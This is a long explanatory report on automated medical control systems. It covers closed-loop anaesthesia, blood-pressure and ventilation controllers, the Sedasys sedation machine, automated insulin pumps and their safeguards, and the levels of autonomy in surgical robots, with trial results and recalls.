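V₁ is the volume of the central tank. CL₁ is how fast the body permanently removes the drug, and CL₂ and CL₃ are how fast the drug moves to and from the other tanks. The drug concentration in the brain follows C₁ after a delay.

One published version of the model, for the anaesthetic propofol, gives a 70-kilogram patient a central volume of 16 litres and clearances of 1.89, 1.79 and 0.67 litres a minute. To reach 3 milligrams per litre, the pump must first give 48 milligrams. It must then replace the drug leaving the central tank, at a rate that starts at 3 × (1.89 + 1.79 + 0.67) = 13 milligrams a minute. As the other tanks fill, this rate falls towards 3 × 1.89 = 5.7 milligrams a minute, so a constant infusion would be too weak at first or too strong later.

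In target-controlled infusion, the anaesthetist picks a drug concentration and the pump uses a model to work out the dose. Pumps that do this are common outside North America. The pump takes no measurements from the patient, so this is not closed-loop control. If the model is wrong for a patient, only the anaesthetist can correct for the error.

Automatic anaesthesia systems adjust drug doses using readings from a brain-wave monitor. The usual monitor turns electrical signals from the forehead into the *bispectral index*, which runs from 0 (no detectable brain activity) to 100 (fully awake). Anaesthetists often aim for 40 to 60. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) describes a Japanese controller that records the index and the estimated propofol concentration as the patient falls asleep. The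 controller fits an S-shaped curve to these pairs, finds the concentration that should hold this patient at 45, and adjusts the infusion to reach it.

The same machine gives remifentanil, a painkiller, even though no pain monitor is in wide use. Remifentanil reduces the amount of propofol a patient needs, but each further increase reduces it by less. The controller estimates this relationship for each patient and aims for the dose beyond which more remifentanil would do little to reduce the propofol needed.

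### Fixed rules or machine learning?

| Controller | How it sets the dose | What it adjusts besides the dose |
|---|---|---|
| PID | The formula above | Nothing |
| Fuzzy logic | Clinicians' if-then rules with blurred boundaries, such as "if the pressure is rather low, give a little more" | Usually nothing |
| Adaptive | A formula that takes account of how the patient has responded so far | Its own gains |
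| Model predictive | A mathematical model forecasts the effect of possible doses, and the controller picks the best | Its forecast, and sometimes the model |

None of these needs machine learning. Nagata and colleagues' controller adapts to each patient, but engineers chose the shape of the curve and the rules for using it. As far as their published descriptions show, the controllers in the trials below also rely on fixed rules and models. Machine learning could supply the sensor reading, for example by forecasting blood pressure as the Hypotension Prediction Index does. It could also replace the controller, but engineers would then find it harder to predict how the system would respond to an unusual patient.

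### Trials of automatic anaesthesia

Nagata and colleagues randomly assigned 120 patients at five hospitals to automatic or manual control of propofol, remifentanil and the muscle relaxant rocuronium. Sedation, pain control and muscle relaxation were all adequate for 87% of the operation under automatic control and 65% under manual control. Neither group had any serious adverse events, and patients in both groups took about the same time to wake up. The researchers set out to show only that automatic control was not much worse than an anaesthetist, partly to avoid making anaesthetists anxious about their jobs.

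The 22-point gap probably exaggerates the benefit. Pain control was almost perfect in both groups, so the difference came from sedation and muscle relaxation. A patient counted as adequately relaxed only if the muscle twitched exactly once in response to four electrical pulses. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that many operations do not need such steady relaxation.

The gain was smaller in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, a multicentre trial in which the anaesthetists in the comparison group already had target-controlled pumps. The bispectral index stayed between 40 and 60 for 84.1% of the time with automatic control and 79.9% without it. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* reports a similar advantage among 119 children aged one to six. The controller changed the propofol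 dose more often than the anaesthetists did, which may be why it kept closer to the target.

Some evidence suggests that automatic control has benefits patients would notice. Seger and Cannesson (2020), in *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia*, cite a meta-analysis in which it shortened recovery and reduced the amount of sedative, and a trial suggesting that patients' thinking recovered better after surgery. They also cite a multicentre trial in which the quality of manual control varied between hospitals but that of automatic control hardly did. They still want more research on whether tighter control matters to patients.

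### Trials of automatic blood-pressure drugs

*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled six randomised trials with 215 patients. Closed-loop controllers kept blood pressure in the target range for 34 percentage points more of the time than clinicians did, and reduced the time it was too low by 18 percentage points. Over two hours, that is about 41 more minutes in range and 22 fewer minutes of low pressure.

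The trials provide almost no information about complications. The best estimate is 27% fewer major complications with automatic control, but the uncertainty range runs from 85% fewer to more than three times as many. None of the trials found a significant difference in time spent in intensive care. Most of the trials lasted only a few hours, and in one the machine also managed the patients' fluids, so its result may not be due to the blood-pressure drug alone.

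Stopping a blood pressure drug sooner under automatic control does not necessarily mean that a patient has recovered faster. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* describes a trial in septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. The 19 patients whose norepinephrine was under fuzzy-logic control came off the drug after a median of 28.5 hours, compared with 57.5 hours for the 20 patients whose doctors adjusted it. However, the controller helped decide when the drug stopped, so the shorter time is not independent evidence of recovery. In the first 28 days, patients in the automatic group had a median of 3 days out of intensive care and the others had 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

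A controller's time in the target range is also meaningful only if the sensor is accurate. In *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, a study of 12 surgical patients with no comparison group, systolic pressure was within 10% of the target 92.4% of the time. An underdamped arterial line overstates systolic pressure, so a controller relying on one could achieve the same result while the patient's true pressure was too low.

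### The large ventilation trial

A ventilator has to control more variables than a drug pump. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a commercial system, measures the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath and uses it to set how much air to deliver each minute. It then calculates the breath size and frequency that deliver this air with the least work. It also measures blood oxygen and adjusts both the oxygen supply and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. When the patient starts to breathe unaided, the system gradually reduces its support, and restores it if the patient struggles. Clinicians choose settings to suit the illness, can override them at any time, and decide when to remove the breathing tube.

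The ACTiVE trial tested this system in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Its results appeared online in December 2025 and in print as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026). The main measure was how many of 28 days a patient was alive and off the ventilator. Patients who died were given a count of zero.

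| | Automatic (602 patients) | Conventional (599 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Time on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 days | 2.6 days |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed rescue treatment, such as being turned face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

None of these differences is statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of the trial for intensive care doctors, notes that ventilation quality was better in the automatic group, but only 13% of patients had enough data for that analysis. The researchers also excluded 313 of the 1,514 randomised patients because they could not get written consent. They excluded about the same share of each group, so this probably did not favour either one.

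Earlier evidence was more encouraging. In a meta-analysis of 62 trials with about 5,000 patients, summarised by NEJM Clinician, automatic weaning (gradually withdrawing the ventilator's support) shortened adults' time on the ventilator by an average of 1.7 days. The most likely reason for the difference is that staff in ACTiVE's conventional group followed a strict protocol and checked at least three times a day whether patients could manage with less support. Automation may help most where staff are too few or too busy to do this.

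If so, ACTiVE is a better result for automation than it first appears, because the machine roughly matched careful experts. The Bottom Line suggests that the machine could save staff work without making ventilation less safe, and calls for research on workload. But the trial excluded patients with severe obesity and several lung and nerve diseases, so it does not show that the machine works for them.

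### Sedasys

Sedasys was a machine for sedating people with propofol during a colonoscopy or an examination of the stomach. Propofol wears off quickly, but too much can stop a patient breathing. Under its US label, only people trained in general anaesthesia may give it, so hospitals had to pay an anaesthesia professional or use slower drugs that a nurse could give. Ethicon, part of Johnson & Johnson, designed Sedasys so that the doctor doing the examination and a nurse could give propofol themselves.

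The FDA approved it in May 2013, for adults who were healthy or had only mild illness. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes what the machine could do alone:

| Change | Who could make it |
|---|---|
| Choose the dose rate and start sedation | Clinician |
| Raise the dose rate | Clinician, within limits set by the machine |
| Give a small extra dose for brief discomfort | Clinician, even during an alarm |
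| Give more oxygen when blood oxygen fell | Sedasys |
| Pause propofol at an early warning, then resume at a lower rate | Sedasys |
| Stop propofol when breathing stopped or oxygen fell too far | Sedasys |
| Restart propofol after such a stop | Clinician |
| Change the drug because of low blood pressure or a slow heartbeat | Clinician |

Sedasys could lighten sedation by itself but not deepen it. This was sensible because too much propofol can kill, while too little is unpleasant. The machine also checked whether patients were responsive by using a sound and a vibrating handset to prompt them to press a button. If they did not respond, it limited further increases in the dose.

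The extra doses were a weak point because the machine warned against them during a breathing alarm but did not block them. In the main trial, clinicians gave at least one extra dose in 77% of colonoscopies, and extra doses made up 27% of the propofol given.

That trial compared Sedasys with the usual nurse-given drugs in 1,000 patients. During colonoscopies, blood oxygen fell too low in 5% of patients with Sedasys and 15% without it, and Sedasys patients recovered in 2.7 minutes instead of 6.3. But 12 of 496 Sedasys patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of 504 patients given the usual drugs (1.0%). Chance could explain the difference, but the FDA was worried because Sedasys users were not trained to rescue someone under general anaesthesia.

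The trial could not separate the effect of the machine from that of the drug. Patients may have recovered faster simply because propofol wears off faster. When the FDA first rejected Sedasys in 2010, it asked for data from a comparison group that included anaesthesiologists, according to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's ASC. The company replied that the agency had never raised the idea before.

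### Why Sedasys failed

Sedasys went on sale in October 2014, and Ethicon withdrew it in March 2016. AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* reports that only a handful of facilities were using it. According to Gapinski (2016), Ethicon said it wanted to invest in faster-growing products and denied that safety was a reason. Gapinski points to poor sales forecasts and reimbursement problems.

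NCSES's *Case study*, a US government summary, blames a lack of demand, which it attributes to opposition from the American Society of Anesthesiologists and to the small number of procedures hospitals could use the machine for. The society had a financial interest in the outcome, but it also had serious objections. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, these included a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016) says the society dropped its opposition after the company agreed to limit the machine to certain procedures.

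The FDA also required an anaesthesia professional to be on site and immediately available, and this restriction probably did more damage. Hospitals could still save money by having one professional cover several rooms, and MIT Technology Review cites a report that they did. But small clinics with no anaesthetist, which would have had the most to gain from Sedasys, could not use it.

Ethicon could have had this restriction lifted by completing two further studies. One was to enrol 866 patients and check that staff responded to every alarm. The other was to follow 7,430 patients and would have failed if two of them had needed rescue by anaesthesia professionals. The FDA lists both as terminated. Ethicon's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms* gives an enrolment of 51 for the first.

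These explanations overlap, since professional opposition helped bring about the limits, and the limits reduced the savings. The public record does not suggest that the control rules failed. The machine had a serious recall in 2015, but this was because unapproved disinfection methods damaged its plastic, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*. Sedasys failed commercially, which is weak evidence about whether automatic sedation is safe.

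### Steady numbers and hidden bleeding

Besides making quick, steady corrections, closed-loop control frees clinicians from tasks that need a lot of attention but little judgement. Avital and colleagues argue that this leaves them more time to think about the patient as a whole. Billard considers reduced workload the clearest benefit of target-controlled pumps, which are less automated than closed-loop systems. But reducing these demands helps only if clinicians turn their attention to the patient. Avital and colleagues also list concerns from an FDA workshop that users would become complacent, lose track of what was happening and lose their skills.

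A more basic problem is that the controlled measurement can misrepresent the patient's condition. Carbon dioxide in the breath normally reflects carbon dioxide in the blood. If a clot blocks an artery in the lung, less carbon dioxide reaches the breath while more builds up in the blood. A simple controller would respond to the low reading by delivering less air when the patient needed more. Seger and Cannesson give lung clots, heart attacks and disconnected tubes as examples of events that distort the reading and that adjusting ventilation cannot fix.

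Even an accurate blood pressure reading can mislead clinicians, because a controller that keeps the pressure steady also prevents the change that would have warned them. Blood pressure is roughly blood flow multiplied by vessel resistance. Suppose a patient starts with a flow of 5 litres a minute and a mean pressure of 75 mmHg, then slowly bleeds into the abdomen. The table leaves out the body's own compensation.

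| Blood flow (litres a minute) | Pressure without the controller | Pressure with the controller | Extra resistance the drug must create |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 75 | None |
| 4 | 60 | 75 | 25% |
| 3 | 45 | 75 | 67% |

The controller works as designed, keeping blood pressure on target during the bleed even as the patient's blood flow falls by two-fifths. Without it, the pressure alarm would sound early. Norepinephrine may restore some of the flow by squeezing blood out of the veins, but it cannot replace the lost blood.

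An anaesthetist can mask a bleed in the same way by turning up the pump, but someone who has raised the dose three times in ten minutes knows they have done so and may wonder why the patient needs more. When a controller raises the dose, the only sign is a changing number on the pump. The simplest remedy is to display the dose as prominently as the blood pressure and sound an alarm when the dose climbs. A later section covers such limits.

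A drug that maintains blood pressure can mask bleeding, and this is most dangerous when the bleeding is slow. The pig in Sriram and colleagues' study had probably lost blood, and the drug could not maintain its pressure. With a slower bleed, the drug could maintain the pressure until the patient was much closer to collapse.

Nobody knows how often automatic controllers hide a bleed. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues pooled six trials in which 106 patients had automatic control. Even if the controllers hid no bleeds in those patients, the true rate could still be nearly 3%.

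Connecting several controllers to one patient could hide more problems. In *Fully automated life support*, Klingert, Peter and colleagues (2018) kept three healthy anaesthetised pigs stable for 72 hours with five automatic systems. The fluid controller calculated a much greater need for fluid when the pigs lay on their backs than on their sides, which may have reflected posture more than a lack of fluid. Klingert and colleagues say that interactions between such systems need much more study. For example, electrical noise might make a brain-wave controller give too much propofol, which lowers blood pressure. A second controller would then add norepinephrine, and the pressure on the monitor would look normal while the patient received too much of both drugs.

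## Automatic insulin delivery

Automatic insulin pumps are probably the most widely used machines that change a drug dose by themselves. Unlike the hospital pumps in the previous section, which have trained staff nearby, they run day and night at home. The patient or a parent supervises them, and that person is asleep for about a third of the time.

Insulin moves glucose, a sugar, from the blood into the body's cells. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none, so they have to take it for life. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. Too little for several hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Doctors usually want glucose to stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Most trials measure *time in range*, the share of the day a patient spends between those limits.

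### What the user still does

A sensor worn on the skin measures glucose every few minutes through a fine thread under the skin. An algorithm on the pump or a phone predicts where glucose is heading and adjusts the pump. The pump gives a slow background flow of insulin (*basal*) and larger single doses (*boluses*) for meals or to bring down high glucose. According to *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of these systems, the algorithms usually follow the same approaches as the hospital controllers (PID, model predictive control or fuzzy logic).

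Most systems are "hybrid": the pump adjusts the background flow of insulin and the user handles meals. Food can raise glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it, so a pump that waits for the sensor reading to rise will respond late. ADCES (2026), the American association of diabetes educators, compares five systems sold in the United States. In four, the user enters the grams of carbohydrate in a meal and starts the dose, ideally 10 to 15 minutes before eating. In the fifth, the iLet, the user only enters whether the meal is usual, larger or smaller, and the pump works out the dose. The user is therefore in the loop for the largest doses and otherwise supervises the pump, a role known as being "on the loop".

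Users also replace sensors and infusion sets (the tubing that carries insulin under the skin), answer alarms, and prick a finger to check the sensor when its reading doesn't match how they feel. ADCES advises treating mild low blood sugar with 5 to 10 grams of carbohydrate instead of the traditional 15, because the pump will already have cut the insulin. Users of the MiniMed 780G system can't change the dose it suggests for a meal, but they can get a bigger dose by entering carbohydrates they aren't eating. ADCES warns them against entering these "fake carbs."

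### More time in range

Early home trials tested automatic insulin delivery cautiously. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* (Thabit, Elleri and colleagues, 2015) pooled results from 40 people who used automatic control only at night. Two episodes of severe low blood sugar occurred, both while the automatic system was not running. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* (Tauschmann, Thabit and colleagues, 2018), a 12-week trial of day-and-night use, reported no such episodes in either group.

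A larger trial followed in 2019, with 168 people aged 14 to 71. Those using Tandem's Control-IQ algorithm spent 71% of their time in range over six months, according to Dexcom's *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomised trials of Control-IQ and estimates that it increases time in range by about 12 percentage points over standard care, or nearly three hours a day.

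Children and teenagers benefit about as much. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) pooled 11 trials with 901 participants and found that time in range rose by 11.5 percentage points. The gain was 19.7 points at night, when nobody is eating and the person supervising the system is asleep, but only 8.5 points during the day.

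The trials provide much less evidence about severe lows, because these are rare. Steiman de Visser and colleagues counted 19 among 841 young people. In the four trials that allowed a comparison, the rate was 1.7 times as high with automatic delivery, but the uncertainty range is from 37% lower to 4.6 times as high. Time below 70 mg/dL fell by only about five minutes a day.

That reduction can be much larger in people who start with more lows. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a trial at 32 centres published in December 2025, compared older MiniMed pumps with injections. Among participants whose average glucose was fairly well controlled at the start, those with automatic pumps spent 4.8 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL, or about 70 minutes a day. Some people in the comparison group had no continuous sensor, so sensors may account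 for part of the difference.

Automatic delivery is also spreading to type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds poorly to it. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 people and found that time in range increased by 22 points. In October 2026 the FDA cleared the twiist system for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. In its main trial, time in range rose from 57% to 73% among 307 adults, with no severe lows (Bellini, 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*).

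### Who makes the dangerous mistakes?

The ketoacidosis result is less reassuring. Steiman de Visser and colleagues conclude that automatic delivery did not increase adverse events, yet seven of the eight cases they counted were in the automatic groups. They estimate that the rate was 2.2 times as high with automatic delivery, with an uncertainty range that excludes equal rates. That range looks too narrow for eight cases. If automatic delivery made no difference, a split at least this uneven would arise about 9% of the time, assuming the share of participants with automatic pumps was the same as in the whole review.

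*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review from August 2026, attributes the cases that do occur to infusion sets or to patients not following their treatment, so the algorithm may not be the cause. Pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so a patient whose tube slips out can run short within hours, while someone who injects long-acting insulin has a reserve.

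Records of everyday use also suggest that users' actions and infusion sets contribute to serious events. In *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*, Ware, Bergford and colleagues (2025) examined 8,604 users of the CamAPS FX algorithm over more than 500,000 days. They found 11 reports of severe low blood sugar, about one for every 125 years of use. Seven apparently happened because users manually gave themselves too much insulin. Of 13 reported cases of ketoacidosis, six occurred while automatic control was off and four involved failed infusion sets.

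These counts probably miss some events, because they include only those that reached the company's safety monitoring. Roman Hovorka, one of the researchers, also runs CamDiab, which makes the algorithm. Still, if most severe lows come from manual doses, taking those doses away from the user could make treatment safer.

### Meals without announcements

In January 2026, CamDiab's *Approval granted for the world’s first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026) announced European approval for an algorithm that doesn't require users to count carbohydrates or give themselves mealtime doses. The feature, CamAPS Liberty, went on general sale in Germany, Austria and Switzerland on 1 September, according to mylife Diabetes Care, whose pump it controls. With Liberty on, the user is on the loop (supervising the system) at meals too.

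People who stop announcing meals probably spend slightly less time in range. *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) tested a different, open-source algorithm on 73 adults. Those who stopped announcing meals finished with 66% of their time in range, compared with 69% for those who continued. After adjustment, the gap was 2.2 points, with an uncertainty range from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better.

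Time in range fell more in a first test of MiniMed's experimental Vivera algorithm. The 24 adults spent 82.3% of their time in range when they announced every meal and 73.8%, about two hours a day less, when they announced none. Bellini notes that they already had unusually good control, so they had more time in range to lose. Even without announcements, they spent no more than 0.3% of their time below 54 mg/dL, a level that doctors consider seriously low.

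Two hours may be a fair exchange for someone worn out by counting carbohydrates, and a very good one for someone who often forgets the mealtime dose. Liberty has no time limit, but Hillis (2026), in *CamAPS Liberty®*, an explainer from the charity Breakthrough T1D, says that systems like it need more testing before people use them constantly. The explainer adds that nobody has studied Liberty in pregnancy or in children under 13.

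Other companies still have users announce meals but add an automatic backup. The FDA cleared the MiniMed Fit pump in November 2026. It can give extra insulin when it detects a meal for which the user forgot to take insulin or took too little, according to MiniMed (2026).

### Counting insulin that has not acted yet

A pump cannot remove insulin once it has been delivered, so its main safeguards prevent it from giving too much. All five American systems can reduce or suspend background insulin delivery when glucose is falling. Control-IQ acts on predicted glucose levels 30 minutes ahead, and Omnipod 5 uses predictions 60 minutes ahead. Omnipod 5 may suspend insulin while glucose is still above target.

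Suspension does nothing about insulin already under the skin, which keeps working for hours. Algorithms therefore keep track of *insulin on board*, the part of earlier doses that has not acted yet, and subtract it from any new correction:

Correction dose = (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board

A patient's correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers their glucose. Suppose it is 40 mg/dL, the target is 110 mg/dL, and insulin acts at a steady rate over four hours (real insulin acts less evenly). At 8 pm the patient's glucose is 230, so the dose is (230 − 110) ÷ 40 = 3 units. By 10 pm, half of the dose has acted and glucose has fallen to 170. This is still well above target, but 1.5 units have yet to act.

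| At 10 pm | Ignoring earlier insulin | Counting it |
|---|---|---|
| New dose | (170 − 110) ÷ 40 = 1.5 units | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 units |
| Insulin still to act | 3 units | 1.5 units |
| Glucose by about 2 am | 170 − 120 = 50 mg/dL | 170 − 60 = 110 mg/dL |

The second dose would have left the patient's glucose seriously low in the middle of the night. Counting still allows insulin that the patient needs. If a snack had kept glucose at 230 until 10 pm, the formula would give 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 more units.

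The protection depends on how long the pump assumes insulin stays active, which users or their clinicians can set on the MiniMed 780G. ADCES lists two hours as the most aggressive choice. In this example, a pump set to two hours would treat the first dose as used up by 10 pm and allow the dangerous second one, unless another limit stopped it.

### Caps, lost sensors and false alarms

Designers also cap how much insulin the system can give. Omnipod 5 gives no automatic boluses and can raise the background flow to at most four times its usual rate. Control-IQ can give an automatic correction bolus at most once an hour. The user and clinician set twiist's maximum background rate. Bellini reports that clinicians who know the system raise this maximum to bring down high glucose faster, which also allows a larger overdose if the sensor is wrong.

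When sensor readings stop, the systems enter quite different fallback modes:

| System | What the pump does | How automatic control continues or returns |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Gives a steady rate set by the algorithm | The user enters a finger-prick reading before a timer runs out; otherwise the pump switches to manual mode |
| Omnipod 5 | Gives a steady rate set by the algorithm | Automatically, when readings return |
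| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | Gives the rates programmed for manual use | Automatically, when readings return |
| twiist | Gives the rates programmed for manual use | Automatically, when readings return |
| iLet | Keeps adjusting insulin using finger-prick readings | The user keeps entering readings, for up to 72 hours |

After 72 hours without a sensor, the iLet stops giving insulin. This prevents it from dosing on old information, but a patient with no other insulin could develop ketoacidosis, so ADCES calls a backup plan vital.

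A recall in November 2026 involved a similar danger. Some Tandem Mobi pumps sounded false alarms for blocked tubing and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery, so a user who slept through the alarm would get no insulin until morning. The company had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault by 28 October, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). The fault was in the blockage detector, which is a safeguard, rather than in the algorithm that sets the dose.

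### Sensors that read falsely low

A sensor that keeps working but gives wrong readings is harder to guard against. Abbott (2025) warned in November that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave falsely low glucose readings. The company traced the fault to one production line, which had made about 3 million sensors for the United States. Users helped expose the problem by reporting wrong readings, according to Abbott's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION*.

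By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. As with the TruDi reports, these counts do not establish the cause. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

The harm that Abbott and the FDA describe comes from people's own decisions. Someone who believes a falsely low reading may eat sugar they do not need, or skip or delay insulin. A lawsuit alleges that this happened to Michael Ford, a 68-year-old Californian who died on 17 November 2025. McCune Law Group, which filed the suit, says that his sensor showed 68 mg/dL when his glucose was 551, and that he ate sugar to raise it.

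An automatic pump could make a similar mistake without a human decision. *Sensor FAQs*, a guide for users, explains that a falsely low reading makes the algorithm reduce or stop insulin, which can lead to high glucose and ketones, the acids behind ketoacidosis. Pressure on the sensor during sleep can have the same effect, though usually only briefly. Some pumps limit the harm from longer errors. If Omnipod 5 has suspended insulin for a long time, it sounds an alarm telling the user to check their glucose and returns to a steady background rate. The 780G also switches to a steady rate if it has delivered the minimum amount of insulin for too long or its checks indicate that the sensor may be wrong.

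A falsely high reading makes the pump give too much insulin, which can become dangerous sooner. Suppose the patient in the earlier example has a true glucose of 110, no insulin on board, and a sensor that reads 60 too high. The screen shows 170, so the pump gives 1.5 units. True glucose falls to 50 while the screen shows 110, which is on target. Neither the low-glucose suspension nor the count of earlier insulin helps, because both calculations look normal. The patient may feel shaky and check with a finger-prick, but could also sleep through the low. In 2024, Abbott recalled some Libre 3 sensors for falsely high readings, with two reported injuries (American College of Physicians [ACP], 2024).

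No public evidence shows that automatic delivery caused any of the injuries or deaths reported in the 2025 recall, but the official notices do not rule it out. They do not give the number of injured people who used automatic pumps. Some may have, because the Libre 3 Plus works with four of the five American systems. Tandem Diabetes Care's *FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus Sensor Readings on the t:slim X2 Insulin Pump* explains that the sensor's readings go straight to the pump's algorithm, which adjusts insulin every five minutes. Investigators could check whether insulin stopped before each injury by matching the pumps' records with the injury reports.

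## Surgical robots that cut or operate by themselves

A person who has taken too much insulin can eat sugar, but nobody can undo a cut through the wrong duct. Surgical robots therefore act by themselves much less than insulin pumps do, although headlines often suggest otherwise. They fall into three groups:

| Group | Who chooses the movements | Examples | Used on patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | The surgeon, from moment to moment | da Vinci | Yes, routinely |
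| Plan-following | The surgeon or a program, within a plan the surgeon approved | Mako, AquaBeam | Yes |
| Learned | A neural network, mostly from camera images | SRT-H | No known cases |

### Robots that the surgeon steers

The best-known surgical robot is Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci. Hospitals around the world have more than 10,000 of them, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a 3D image from inside the patient and moves two hand controls. The robot's arms move only when the surgeon's hands do, copying their movements on a smaller scale and filtering out tremor.

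Almost a quarter of operations in the United States involve a robot, and a surgeon controls its every movement, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). Surgeons do control every movement of da Vinci, but not of some robots described below.

In September 2026, Intuitive announced European clearance for da Vinci 5 instruments that let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling forces. The company also says the da Vinci 5 has more than 10,000 times the computing power of an earlier model. But Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that the surgeon still controls the camera and the instruments.

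In 2026, a team at the University of California San Diego used humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live, non-primate mammals, with one robot in the first operation and two in the second. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Meet 'Surgie'* credits the robot with performing live surgery, but the article explains that a surgeon, Shanglei Liu, operated it remotely. The humanoids are therefore surgeon-controlled robots, like da Vinci. Liu says they cost a fraction of the price of current systems and take up less room, which could suit rural hospitals. The team also wants to develop an autonomous surgical assistant, according to The News International's *Humanoid robot performs first-ever surgery in major medical breakthrough*, but these two operations did not test one.

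### Robots that follow an approved plan

Stryker's Mako is a robotic arm for hip and knee replacements. Before the operation, software builds a model of the joint from a CT scan, and the surgeon approves a plan for which parts of the bone to remove. During a knee replacement, the surgeon pushes a saw that the arm holds. The saw moves freely within the planned cut, but at the edge the surgeon feels the arm resist, somewhat like a wall.

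A simple boundary of this kind works like a spring:

Resisting force = stiffness × distance past the boundary

With a hypothetical stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre, a saw that strays 1 millimetre past the boundary meets a force of 20 newtons, about the weight of 2 kilograms. At 3 millimetres, the force is 60 newtons. This resistance protects the patient if the surgeon's hand slips, but not if the boundary is in the wrong place. If the tracker attached to the bone shifts by 2 millimetres, the boundary shifts too. The arm would then resist correct cuts on one side and allow incorrect ones on the other.

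*ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes current knee robots as mainly assistive. They guide or constrain planned cuts under continuous supervision, and have little ability to detect changes during the operation or adapt to them. In the clinical studies it cites, robots positioned implants more accurately than surgeons using conventional guides.

AquaBeam cuts tissue by itself during Aquablation, a treatment for an enlarged prostate. The surgeon uses an ultrasound image to mark which tissue to remove and which to spare, and the robot then sweeps a high-pressure water jet through the area marked for removal. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) call AquaBeam the first FDA-cleared robot to remove tissue autonomously in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*. They presumably mean soft tissue, because robots that mill bone are older. Kilmer, Henrich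 and colleagues (2026) date the start of autonomous surgery to 1991, when a robot called PROBOT removed prostate tissue, in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*.

With Mako, the surgeon is in the loop because the saw advances only when the surgeon pushes it. With AquaBeam, the surgeon is on the loop, watching the jet and ready to stop it.

A fixed plan works best when the tissue keeps its shape. Bone does, so a tracker attached to it can show where the planned cut lies throughout the operation. The prostate is soft, but the water jet works from inside it while ultrasound shows the surrounding tissue. A gallbladder or a loop of bowel changes shape whenever an instrument pulls on it, so a plan can be out of date within seconds.

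### How many robots are at each level?

The most widely cited count comes from Lee and colleagues' review of 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. Shahid and colleagues repeat the review's percentages for levels 1 and 3 of the six-level autonomy scale. The numbers of robots below are calculated from those percentages, and the level 2 row is the remainder.

| Level | Robots | Share |
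|---|---|---|
| 1: robot assistance | 42 | 86% |
| 2: task autonomy | 4 | 8% |
| 3: conditional autonomy | 3 | 6% |
| 4 and 5: high and full autonomy | 0 | 0% |

Pescio and colleagues, in contrast, write that most commercial systems are at level 0. The disagreement is mostly about whether a robot that only copies the surgeon's movements belongs at level 0, as on the original scale, or at level 1, where Lee and colleagues put it. Shahid and colleagues include both views in their introduction, saying that early systems such as da Vinci had no machine autonomy and then citing the count that puts 86% of robots at level 1. Both reviews agree, however, that the surgeon makes the movements with most robots on sale.

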